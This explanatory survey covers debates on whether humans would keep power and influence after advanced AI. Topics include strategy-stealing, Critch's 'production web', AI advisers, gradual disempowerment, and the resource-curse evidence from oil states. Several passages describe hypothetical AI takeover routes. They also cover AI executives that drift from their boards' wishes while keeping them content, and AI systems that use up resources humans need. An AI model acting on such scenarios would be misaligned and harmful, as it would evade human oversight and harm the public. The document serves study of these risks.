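Defenders with equally capable AI may still lose if destroying things is easier than protecting them. The researcher Steven Byrnes raised this objection in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. A pandemic or a collapse of the food supply would kill people and leave machines unharmed. The defenders would also have to respect laws and customs and settle disagreements, and they might be using AI they had deliberately restrained for safety.

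If Byrnes is right, a group of humans could understand an attacker's plan perfectly and still gain nothing by copying it. For example, releasing a second plague would not protect anyone from the first. The defenders would need a different plan, which may require far more resources than the attack. The same problem weakens Christiano's majority backstop, because controlling 99% of resources is little use to people who are already dying.

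Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful about defence. The well-known forecast *AI 2027* includes a scenario in which an unaligned AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that the forecast gives the attacker the technology of 2030 but leaves the defenders with the slow institutions of 2025. If the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He also imagines tiny filters inside the body, and a system that generates instructions for adjusting people's immune systems in direct response to the discovery of a new pathogen.

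This is strategy-stealing at the level of industrial capacity, since the defenders match the attacker's ability to build things but use it for a different plan. It requires the second-strongest AI to be aligned and its owners to start early, because the filters would have to be in place almost everywhere before the attack, and the attacker can choose when to strike. Defenders may at least know what to prepare for. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the routes to a takeover are fairly predictable and include exploiting flaws in computer systems, manipulating people and seizing critical infrastructure.

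### How good the approximation is

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted the argument under favourable conditions. In a comment on Christiano's essay, he wrote that if people have solved alignment, control 99% of resources and aren't fighting among themselves, they will probably keep at least 99%. He was less sure how the world would get into that position. He usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and he expected the AI to end up with most of the resources.

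Other readers were more doubtful. The site let them estimate the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median of the 23 answers was 28%, and only four were above 50%. Byrnes answered 20% and Finnveden 21%. The group was too small and self-selected to settle the matter, but the answers show that strategy-stealing was contested even among people interested enough to discuss it.

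Christiano had listed many of these difficulties himself, and he credits Dai with emphasising two: uneven persuasion, and the possibility that AIs with simple goals would cooperate more easily. He grants that the assumption is strictly false but thinks it is close enough to true to reason with, as long as people also consider each failure as a separate risk. Some failures may have technical solutions, and he thinks people could deal with others by coordinating.

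## The case that aligned AI advisers would prevent bad collective outcomes

People often fail to coordinate even when they can see the danger. Optimists think aligned AI would help them coordinate better, mainly because everyone would have excellent advice.

Anyone could ask an AI adviser where things are heading and how to change course, perhaps through a new way of cooperating. The person asking only has to care what happens to her and have an adviser that forecasts well and tells the truth, even if she isn't far-sighted or public-spirited.

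On this view, a disaster that nobody wanted would be a sign that alignment had failed, because AI that advised people well at every stage would not have let them end up dead or powerless. Critics mostly attack this inference.

### The production web

Much of the argument developed in replies to a story by Andrew Critch, a researcher interested in AI races between companies and between nations. He told it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

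In the story, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can manage their staff directly, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The automated firms trade with one another faster than any human could. Together with robot factories, builders and power companies, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, machines do nearly all of the web's work, and the former employees have generous retirement packages.

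People enjoy plentiful, cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies have done harm. The web switches to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories too much to shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

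Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up with the web. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones relax theirs.

Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Competition keeps the production web going in the same way, because if one company fixes its AI or shuts it down, another can take its place. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build AI that objects to pushing humans aside.

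### What an aligned chief executive would tell the board

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano asked how this could happen if each company's AI was aligned with its shareholders. A company with aligned AI would also automate, join the production web and produce as much as it could, but it would still pass the proceeds to its shareholders. Christiano couldn't see at what point in Critch's story the AIs stopped trying to benefit them.

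He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board. Even if every other firm was behaving badly, the AI would want human help to prevent the bad outcome. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity for its factories.

Another commenter objected that companies today try to raise their share price, which isn't the same as serving their shareholders. A company can become more valuable by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor in which they also own shares. Christiano's argument therefore depends on an AI that serves the owners' interests as a whole.

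The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy also thought that the AI systems in the story were misaligned with their users. Kosoy accepted that AIs working for different people could end up in a tragedy of the commons, where each does what is best for its own user and everyone is worse off. Better design might prevent this, and people could ask their aligned AI to do that design work. An uncooperative AI would also have a reason to rebuild itself as a cooperative one if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

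How small the chance can be depends on how much an AI loses by rebuilding itself. Suppose a deal is worth 100 to each side and is possible only if both AIs have rebuilt themselves. If an AI loses 1 by rebuilding, doing so is worthwhile whenever the other side is more than 1% likely to rebuild too. If it loses 50, perhaps because a cooperative AI is easier to exploit, the chance has to be above 50%. Kosoy wanted more research but found it plausible that anyone who solved alignment would have more or less solved cooperation.

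### The board that stops asking

Critch replied that the board does get its warning. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the members correct it when its decisions aren't quite what they want. But the meetings take time, and the company starts losing deals to rivals that meet less often, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI warns the members that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway.

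Every other board does the same, and each wishes the others would stop. Nobody arranges a truce, and Critch notes that antitrust law may block one. The companies become a little less aligned with human values at every step, even though each AI follows its instructions and gives honest advice. Critch therefore thought that an extra researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries could bargain than by making alignment cheaper.

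He also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The comparison is apt if small errors compound, but they need not compound if the owners can still notice and reverse them.

Christiano answered that an AI like this is clearly misaligned. It keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the members really want, which alignment research is meant to prevent. This is a serious failure, like that of an assistant who takes your property and gives it back only if you check on him every day.

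Their disagreement was partly about the meaning of a word, but another commenter pointed out that it also depended on how much work a check-in takes, which is a factual question. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI was nearly aligned to begin with, and competition has removed a safeguard that took little effort. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly misaligned, and the check-ins kept this from showing.

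Christiano also thought competition works too slowly to do what Critch feared. In his example, most people save 99% of their income and one person saves 95%. He estimated that this person's share of wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case. Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost little in such a rich economy, so owners who paid for it would hardly fall behind.

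Critch agreed about the long run but thought the advantage of ignoring human values could be large early on, when machines are still replacing people and a few months' lead matters.

### Governments with advisers

The researcher Carl Shulman thought governments would intervene. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced at least two fifths of the world's output and a larger share of its computing industry. Those governments regulate companies for much weaker reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned enough not to lie about something so important, the advisers would tell leaders that unregulated AI was going to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves.

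A few great powers could then force everyone else to slow down. Shulman thought they were few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to lose much of their competitiveness and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He compared the problem to avoiding nuclear war, in which leaders have a direct personal stake, rather than to climate policy. The plan could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone stopped them.

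Critch replied that the change might be too gradual to prompt a summit. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction starts to put efficient business ahead of those values, and the whole culture becomes more productive. When the second culture begins to feel threatened, the first culture's leaders are too weak to restrain the faction, so the second culture lets a similar faction grow.

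Critch put the chance of such a race ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. But a good adviser should notice a slow trend and predict where it leads. The race would therefore end in extinction only if leaders didn't ask about the trend or decided that stopping it wasn't worth it. Shulman granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

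Another commenter described how honest advisers could cause a war by being wrong. Two governments let AI systems handle military decisions because they wrongly believe the systems are very good at them. Each AI threatens automatic retaliation and persuades its leaders that this is safe, which it sincerely believes. A false alarm then starts a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop.

Shulman expected an AI powerful enough to have such a role to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. The commenter was less sure, because leaders who see an AI do well at many other tasks may assume it is good at this one too. Nobody can build up a track record on wars that end civilisation, so a government would have to trust its adviser on the question where it had the least evidence that the adviser was reliable.

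### Self-interest as a reason to listen

The dispute resumed when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop people from gradually losing influence. People might notice this and still fail to stop it, because the pressure to replace them in one institution would spread to the others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect their incomes while companies that profit from automation spent some of their growing wealth on influencing it.

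Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary self-interest would prevent this. A shareholder who learns that a new company structure will strip her of control can vote against it. She doesn't need to make a deal with anyone or care about humanity. Greenblatt expects people to ask their AI systems what each proposed arrangement would lead to, and doubts that people could solve alignment without anyone asking this.

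Greenblatt sees little danger in letting AI make nearly all the decisions, as long as people still choose how to spend the profits. This partly answers Critch's story about the board. The members could stop approving individual deals and lose very little, provided they could still claim the proceeds and dismiss the AI. Greenblatt thinks they would be foolish to tell the AI to serve the company's mission instead of the people who control the company, and he expects nearly all of them to avoid this mistake.

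Greenblatt claims only that some humans would keep power, and he accepts that advice may not solve problems that require coordination. In principle, everyone could seek power and do so much damage to one another that some non-human system ends up with nearly everything, but he hasn't seen a plausible account of how that would happen.

### Krueger's two groups

David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that leaders who wait for advice will lose to those who don't. He argues that once an AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, a company that lets people deliberate for hours or weeks will destroy itself. He thinks the leaders who survive will be those who feel powerful while handing more and more decisions to machines.

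Krueger illustrates this with two rival groups, A and B, each made up of humans and AI. Humans start out in charge of both. The humans in A ask their AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask for the same thing, provided they stay in charge. The group with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that A will survive but its humans will no longer be in power.

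This conclusion depends heavily on the rule about who survives. If B finishes the week with 99.9% of A's power, it disappears, so even a tiny competitive disadvantage eliminates B. Greenblatt asked why both groups couldn't survive, how much power B would lose, and whether it would keep losing it.

He proposed a different version with two AI companies, A and B. A wants only its own AI systems and their descendants to have power, while B wants its humans to control as much as possible. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and whoever is ahead wins everything. If people have solved alignment, B's AI can seek power in the same way as A's and let its humans decide later how to use that power, so B wins almost half the time.

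If they haven't solved alignment, B might pause for a month to work on it, which Greenblatt guesses would succeed half the time. B then needs a head start of more than a month, which it has in two cases out of six. Its chance of winning is 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six. This is a third of its earlier chance, but the drop comes from the unsolved alignment problem and from A not caring about human control.

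Greenblatt thought the disagreement depended on whether B loses competitiveness once or continually. If B loses 10% of its power relative to A and then grows just as fast, it will still have 90% as much power as A a century later. If staying in charge instead makes B lose 1% relative to A every week, B has about 59% of A's power after one year and 7% after five.

Krueger expects the trade-off between alignment and competitiveness to recur. An aligned AI might honestly tell its owners that it can build a successor that will beat their competitors but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. He thinks people would accept. If they accepted ten such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35%. Using even a perfectly aligned AI would be a risk for people who couldn't verify its alignment. Careful checks are expensive, and a company that skipped them could release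 its product first.

Greenblatt accepts that an AI might fail to align its successor, but he counts this as part of the one-time loss. He hopes AI systems will reach a point where they actively try to keep humans in power and improve their own alignment. He is probably right if a method that works for one generation of AI also works for the next. If each generation needs new research and new checks, Krueger's description of a weekly contest is more accurate.

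Another commenter supported Krueger with an example of two firms that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends $5,000 on one human worker and the rest on five AI workers, while the other spends it all on ten AI workers. Investors would prefer the second firm. Greenblatt agreed that people might all lose their jobs, but pointed out that keeping humans alive is cheap, since feeding everyone costs around 1% of the world's output. The two-firm example shows that human workers are expensive, but a firm with ten AI workers can still have a human owner.

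### Advice that people don't want

Byrnes, who had doubted that defenders could protect the world from a hostile AI, was torn about whether AI advice would help. On the pessimistic side, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't create any. As president of Venezuela, Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, and Byrnes thinks they would all have told him that price controls would hurt the country. Chávez either didn't ask, didn't listen or had other priorities. Byrnes sees no reason to think that an AI economist would have changed Chávez's mind.

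People can also choose advisers that suit them. Religious fundamentalists would avoid an AI known for talking believers out of their faith, and someone who has already reached a conclusion can use AI to find better arguments for it.

Byrnes's most telling example is the American government's restriction of COVID testing early in the pandemic. Officials could have seen that this was a bad idea without a superhuman adviser. He suspects that junior officials asked what the standard procedure was, that senior ones asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them, and that nobody asked whether to outlaw testing. An aligned AI could have answered the officials' questions correctly without leading them to legalize testing.

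He also questions whether a terrible outcome proves that the AI was misaligned. A person may want a long life but also not want to rock the boat or examine a cherished belief. If these wishes conflict, she may still end up miserable or dead even if an AI follows her preferences as faithfully as possible.

Christiano could reply that an aligned AI serves the preferences its user would have on reflection. Byrnes answers that the wisdom then comes from the developers, who decided that the user's considered preferences count for more than her immediate ones. He thinks this might be a good thing. But people who aren't yet wise will choose which AI to build and use. An AI designed to make them wiser also has to influence them, which weakens their control over it and leaves the developers less room for error.

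One commenter suggested that people who ignore advice lose influence, like people who don't save, while those who listen keep theirs. If only 1% of people listened, humanity might lose 99% of its influence over the future, a severe but not total loss, and the listeners could try to help the others.

This may work for shares of influence but not for treaties. If half of decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate an end to a race to weaken AI oversight and the other half refuse, the race goes on. If an agreement requires twenty companies to join, and each independently has a 95% chance of following good advice, the chance that all of them join is about 36%. With three governments it is about 86%, which is why Shulman's plan relies on a few great powers that can force everyone else to comply.

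### Advisers with divided loyalties

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubted that the people who run institutions are as free to act as Greenblatt assumes. A prime minister receives status and money in return for serving the state, and the state's needs shape what seems right to her. She may sincerely believe she is in charge. When she asks an AI for advice, her question may already reflect what the state needs.

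Kulveit also asked whom the adviser would work for. Suppose an aligned AI tells its user that humanity is losing control and that only a massive reform of government can prevent it. It then apologises that it can't explain how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers are watching, and offers mental health tips instead.

The objection is strongest where the law blocks the remedy or where overseers treat all serious opposition as subversion. In a working democracy, an adviser could still help its user draft a bill, start a campaign or find allies without breaking the law. Greenblatt's shareholders would have even less trouble, since they can change how a company is run by voting.

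The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, worries about advisers that answer to several people with conflicting goals. He imagines a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want its written principles to put world peace first, others want them to favour the national interest, and the AI ends up with a muddled mixture of the two. Factions keep trying to edit the principles, until the AI mostly promotes the growth of one power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised.

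Duvenaud doesn't expect known biases to stop people from relying on AI. He compares AI to Wikipedia, which he considers biased on many political topics but still the best source for anyone who doesn't know an expert. If AI advisers become similarly trusted, many people could share the same blind spots, and a second opinion from another user's AI might not reveal them.

### Whether smarter negotiators reach agreement

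Duvenaud accepts that Greenblatt may be right. He expects AI systems that serve individuals or organisations to start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment at some point, because it threatens the people they serve. But he doesn't know whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together.

He gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement that humans had missed. But they might also compete to be the first to make a binding threat, since a state that has already committed can leave the next move to its rivals. States with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave them with nothing.

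Better advice helps most when people fail to coordinate because they have misunderstood the situation. If every state wrongly believes that the others want war, honest and capable advisers can correct the mistake. They may be less useful when the states understand the situation but disagree about who should give up what. Another commenter on the paper described the result as a race between people's growing ability to set up agreements and their growing ability to undermine them, and thought agreements would probably win.

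Duvenaud thinks things might turn out fine if people can coordinate easily, but he fears that if coordination is hard, they could walk into a trap "with eyes wide open".

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects it to be very difficult. He argues that if people can't agree to pause AI development, they have little hope of agreeing to limit AI's use, which is much harder to police than a pause. For example, a law might require a human to approve every important decision, but that person could sign whatever the AI recommended. Anyone who argued or slowed things down would risk being fired.

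His comparison suggests that the timing of a warning matters as much as its quality. In the 2021 discussion, Shulman noted that the world had only a few giant AI companies and a couple of leading chip firms. Governments that act while this is still true have few businesses to regulate. If they wait until AI runs most companies, they have to restrain millions of users who depend on it and whose competitors also use it.

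## The case that people have influence because they are needed as workers

An adviser can help people use the influence they have but can't restore influence they have lost. Critics of the share-preservation claim argue that automation would take away most people's main source of bargaining power. A typical worker owns little. She matters to her employer because the firm would earn less if she left, and to her government because it taxes her wages. Workers like her have leverage because they can withdraw work or cooperation that benefits others.

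The argument is that the lasting-assets premise fails for people who have only their labor to sell. A farm owner can let robots do the work and keep the harvest, but a bookkeeper whose only asset is her skill has nothing left to sell once software keeps books for less than the cost of her food. Her own AI can copy the farmer's plan for getting richer, but she can't use that plan without a farm.

### What a strike can win

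Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a week, and its ruler taxes this at 40%. Workers account for 55 of the 100, and machines and land for the rest. In a general strike, output drops to 45 and the ruler's weekly income falls from 40 to 18. (A real strike would cost more, because many machines stand idle without operators.) If the strike lasts ten weeks, the ruler loses 220, more than a tenth of a year's revenue. A ruler who cares only about revenue would therefore spend up to 220 on schools or pensions to prevent the strike.

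Now suppose automation has cut the workers' contribution to 5. A general strike leaves output at 95, and the ruler still collects 38 a week. A ten-week strike would cost the ruler only 20, or about 1% of a year's revenue, so the ruler will refuse any demand above 20. Excellent AI advisers might help the strikers get the full 20 when they would otherwise settle for 10, but bargaining advice cannot raise that limit.

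But if automation also makes the economy eleven times larger, 5% of the new output is worth as much as 55% of the old. The strike again costs the ruler 220, so workers can demand as many schools and pensions as before, though these now take up about 1% of the budget. People could therefore stay comfortable while losing nearly all their relative influence.

Leverage also depends on how quickly the ruler can replace the strikers. If machines can take over after a week, the ruler loses 2 instead of 20. Workers therefore lose leverage once a machine could do their jobs, even before anyone installs it. On the other hand, a few workers may be indispensable. If the last 5% includes the only technicians who can keep the power stations running, their walkout could stop everything else. Labour's share of output is therefore only a rough guide to what workers can demand.

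### How economies, cultures and states depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed its people.

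The influence people have as workers is clearest in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and pay for labour about 60%. Businesses grow and roast coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere, and businesses will start to make whatever the money's new owners want.

Employers would have strong reasons to replace human workers with AI. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also owe their human staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, and they face few such rules for AI. Some of the damage could begin before a profession is automated. Students who expect AI to take it over may decide not to train for it, and firms may stop teaching it, which would leave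 them with fewer skilled people and more reason to automate.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or government payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become too expensive for many people even as the economy booms. Entertainment and other goods that need little more than computing stay cheap.

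Their account of culture treats ideas and customs as competitors that spread from person to person. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to lose ground, because their communities failed or fell behind others. AI systems that write, share and absorb material could keep such an ideology going regardless of what it did to people. A small early example is "Sydney", the volatile, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later systems. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in other companies' models.

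Culture is the weakest part of the case for leverage, though. An ideology's need for human followers gives each follower little bargaining power, and many ideologies have done terrible harm despite that need. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was only ever partial.

States need people to pay taxes, work as administrators, and serve as soldiers and police, who could refuse an order. This need has given governments a reason to build schools and share power. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies about two generations later. A government funded by revenue from AI companies would have less reason to build schools or share power.

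Elected politicians could still formally make decisions while relying on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Citizens might then need AI of their own just to follow what their government was doing.

### How pressure spreads

Each of these systems can influence the others that might keep it in check. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

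Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. Suppose companies stop paying wages, and the government taxes the companies to give everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for money on a government that used to depend on them. This reverses the strike example, because the ruler could now threaten to cut off the citizens' income. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI content carries a similar risk, because it gives officials more power over what voters read and hear.

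Laws could slow automation by taxing AI revenue, subsidising human work or restricting what AI systems may own. However, the more such a law costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such laws to delay automation at best.

Their argument is more convincing about the direction of these pressures than about how strong they are. They do not estimate how fast a government would neglect citizens it no longer needed, or how long laws and elections could slow this down. The best available evidence on these questions comes from countries whose governments already get their revenue from something other than their citizens' work.

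### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) make this comparison in detail in *The Intelligence Curse*. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up poorer and worse governed than one would expect. A government that gets its income from oil has little to gain from productive citizens. It needs enough roads and workers to get the oil to port, but better schools won't bring in more oil money. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to face the same incentives.

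Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the organisation's hold on power. In their view, this explains both public universities and the free meals that technology companies offered to attract programmers. They argue that even jobs in which people prefer a human could be at risk. Parents may always want human teachers, but a state that no longer profits from educated citizens has less reason to pay for schools.

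Within companies, they expect automation to start with the most junior jobs and move up. A firm first hires fewer graduates, which saves money without any dismissals. As AI improves, the firm stops hiring juniors altogether, then uses a recession or a bad quarter as an occasion to lay off those who remain. Managers lose their jobs next, and eventually some boards may find that the company runs best with no human employees. Regulation, unions and cautious executives could all slow this down.

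Automation would also remove the usual way for people without money to gain influence. Investors today pay enormous sums for talented people, who are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work on someone else's project. If AI is more talented than any of them, anyone with enough money can buy as many copies of it as they like. Drago and Laine fear a society in which a family's position depends forever on what it owned when AI replaced human workers.

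One objection is that companies need customers, so it would hurt them if everyone became poor. Drago and Laine answer that companies can sell to one another, to governments and to the rich. The café chain would close, but the power company could do better than ever by supplying data centres.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil states still need people in their offices and armies, and they know that their oil will run out or lose its value, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries. AI doesn't run out, and it keeps improving. But the comparison assumes that a few companies and states collect most of the profit. That is true of a government that owns the only oil field, but if many firms sold equally good AI, competition would lower prices and pass much of the gain on to customers.

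### Whether oil has held back democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, is the standard statistical study. Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether those that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, had lower democracy scores five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, past scores, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated a loss of 1.5 points for a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria.

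Ross found no such effect for exports of food and other crops. Farming employs more people than drilling, and most of the money from it goes to private sellers rather than the state. The finding fits the labour argument but doesn't prove that labour is the reason, because a ruler with oil money can also buy off opponents and pay for more police.

Oil-rich countries may also differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. Researchers often deal with this by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross reports in a footnote that when he tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

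In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied the same method to data going back to 1800 and found no sign of a resource curse. They also followed 53 resource-dependent countries over time and concluded that at most eight of them might have suffered from one.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, so most of the two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effect. Foreign companies then kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers. The difference remains when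 Andersen and Ross compare each country with itself over time.

They also point out a flaw in the study of the 53 countries. Most of those countries became more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress over the same period. Lall reanalysed the data in 2017, treating missing values differently, and also found that oil began to hold back democracy after the nationalisations.

Oil did little visible harm to democracy while foreign firms took the profits. The harm appeared once rulers had the money themselves, which supports the argument about leverage.

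*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the group average. Fifteen years after the peak, their scores were about 9 percentage points above the trend. Government revenue fell soon after output peaked, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive.

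Andersen and colleagues can't rule out that other events happened to coincide with the peaks, but they consider it unlikely. If they are right, the harm is partly reversible, since rulers who lose their oil income have to rely on their citizens again, though a government that gets its income from AI might never have to.

### Exceptions to the resource curse

Most of this research examines why dictatorships with oil stay dictatorships, rather than whether a democracy would decay if it stopped needing its workers. The evidence on the second question is more encouraging. Ross estimated that a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income was $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points at $8,000. Large discoveries did no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Drago and Laine also cite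 a 2019 study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not.

Norway is the best-known success. Its national fund holds more than $1.7 trillion of invested oil money, or over $300,000 for each citizen. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press, long before anyone found the oil. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway.

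Even Norway has always needed its workers. Its fuel exports were about 13% of the economy in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a windfall, but its voters did so while the state still needed most of them to work.

Latin America is another exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Taxation doesn't always lead to democracy either. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who saw little sign that heavy taxation there had ever led people to demand a say in government, although it had caused revolts.

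Together, the studies suggest that money from outside the population helps undemocratic rulers stay in power. They are much weaker evidence that such money would destroy a well-established democracy. But no government in the data could replace nearly all of its country's workers, so the studies can't settle what would happen if one could.

### Why elites extended the vote

In a well-known theory, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that ordinary people in nineteenth-century Europe got the vote through a different kind of leverage, the threat of revolution. Elites who feared revolution could promise to spend more on the poor, but they could break that promise once the unrest died down. Extending the vote made the promise credible because it gave poorer citizens a lasting say over taxes and spending. In Britain, the Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867 both followed mass agitation.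 Other scholars put more weight on politicians who hoped to win the new voters' support.

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people didn't win the vote simply by being useful workers, so they won't necessarily lose it when they stop being useful. The vote was valuable because it would outlast the threat that had produced it. But elites gave way because repression looked harder or more dangerous than reform. If AI makes repression easy, a future elite would have less reason to let people keep the vote.

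Fear of revolt may also explain why some oil states treat their people much better than others. Drago and Laine draw on a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to protect themselves, as Oman's ruler did.

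Drago and Laine doubt that this would work in an automated autocracy. A ruler who has bought people's loyalty can always go back to repression. With AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, the ruler might not fear a revolt in the first place.

### People who already do no paid work

The main reply to the labour argument is that many people already live securely without working. Employers do not depend on the labour of pensioners or young children, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on both. Pensioners vote, children have parents who vote, and the law protects them all. The same arrangement might work for everyone. An automated economy could more easily afford to support people who do not work, and a party that promised to share out the profits of AI would appeal to nearly every voter.

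Critics can answer that these groups depend on workers. Children will grow up to pay taxes. Pensioners paid taxes for decades, and current taxpayers expect to retire. Workers with children or elderly parents also have a personal reason to defend schools and pensions. If nobody worked, all these ties between recipients and the people who pay would disappear. The payments would come from companies and officials who did not need the recipients.

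Votes and laws also rely on people to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that courts and public offices apply the law through human judgement, which AI may gradually replace. If it does, an election will protect citizens only if the winners still control the systems that carry out their decisions.

Pensioners show that people who produce nothing can still receive an income, and that governments can find it hard to take away a benefit once voters rely on it. It is harder to judge whether such protection could last indefinitely. If there were a 1% chance each year that a war, a budget crisis or an ambitious government would permanently strip people of their protection, they would have about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance would be about 90%. The two sides disagree mainly about how large this risk would be once nobody with power needed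 the public's work. Evidence from existing groups of non-workers cannot settle this, because all of them live among people who work.

### Measuring the loss of leverage

Wages may give little warning. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. One way this can happen is that people become more productive at the tasks AI can't yet do, until there are too few of those tasks for everyone. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60%, where it had been for over a century. But their model implies that we would see roughly this early on whether or not wages later collapse.

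Hiring may be a more sensitive measure. In April 2025, Drago and Laine reported that AI was starting to reduce the hiring of junior analysts and cause some layoffs. If they are right that firms cut recruitment before they dismiss anyone, young people looking for a first job will feel the change well before total employment falls. They also quote the economic researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below what a person needs to live on before 2045, and about two in three before 2125.

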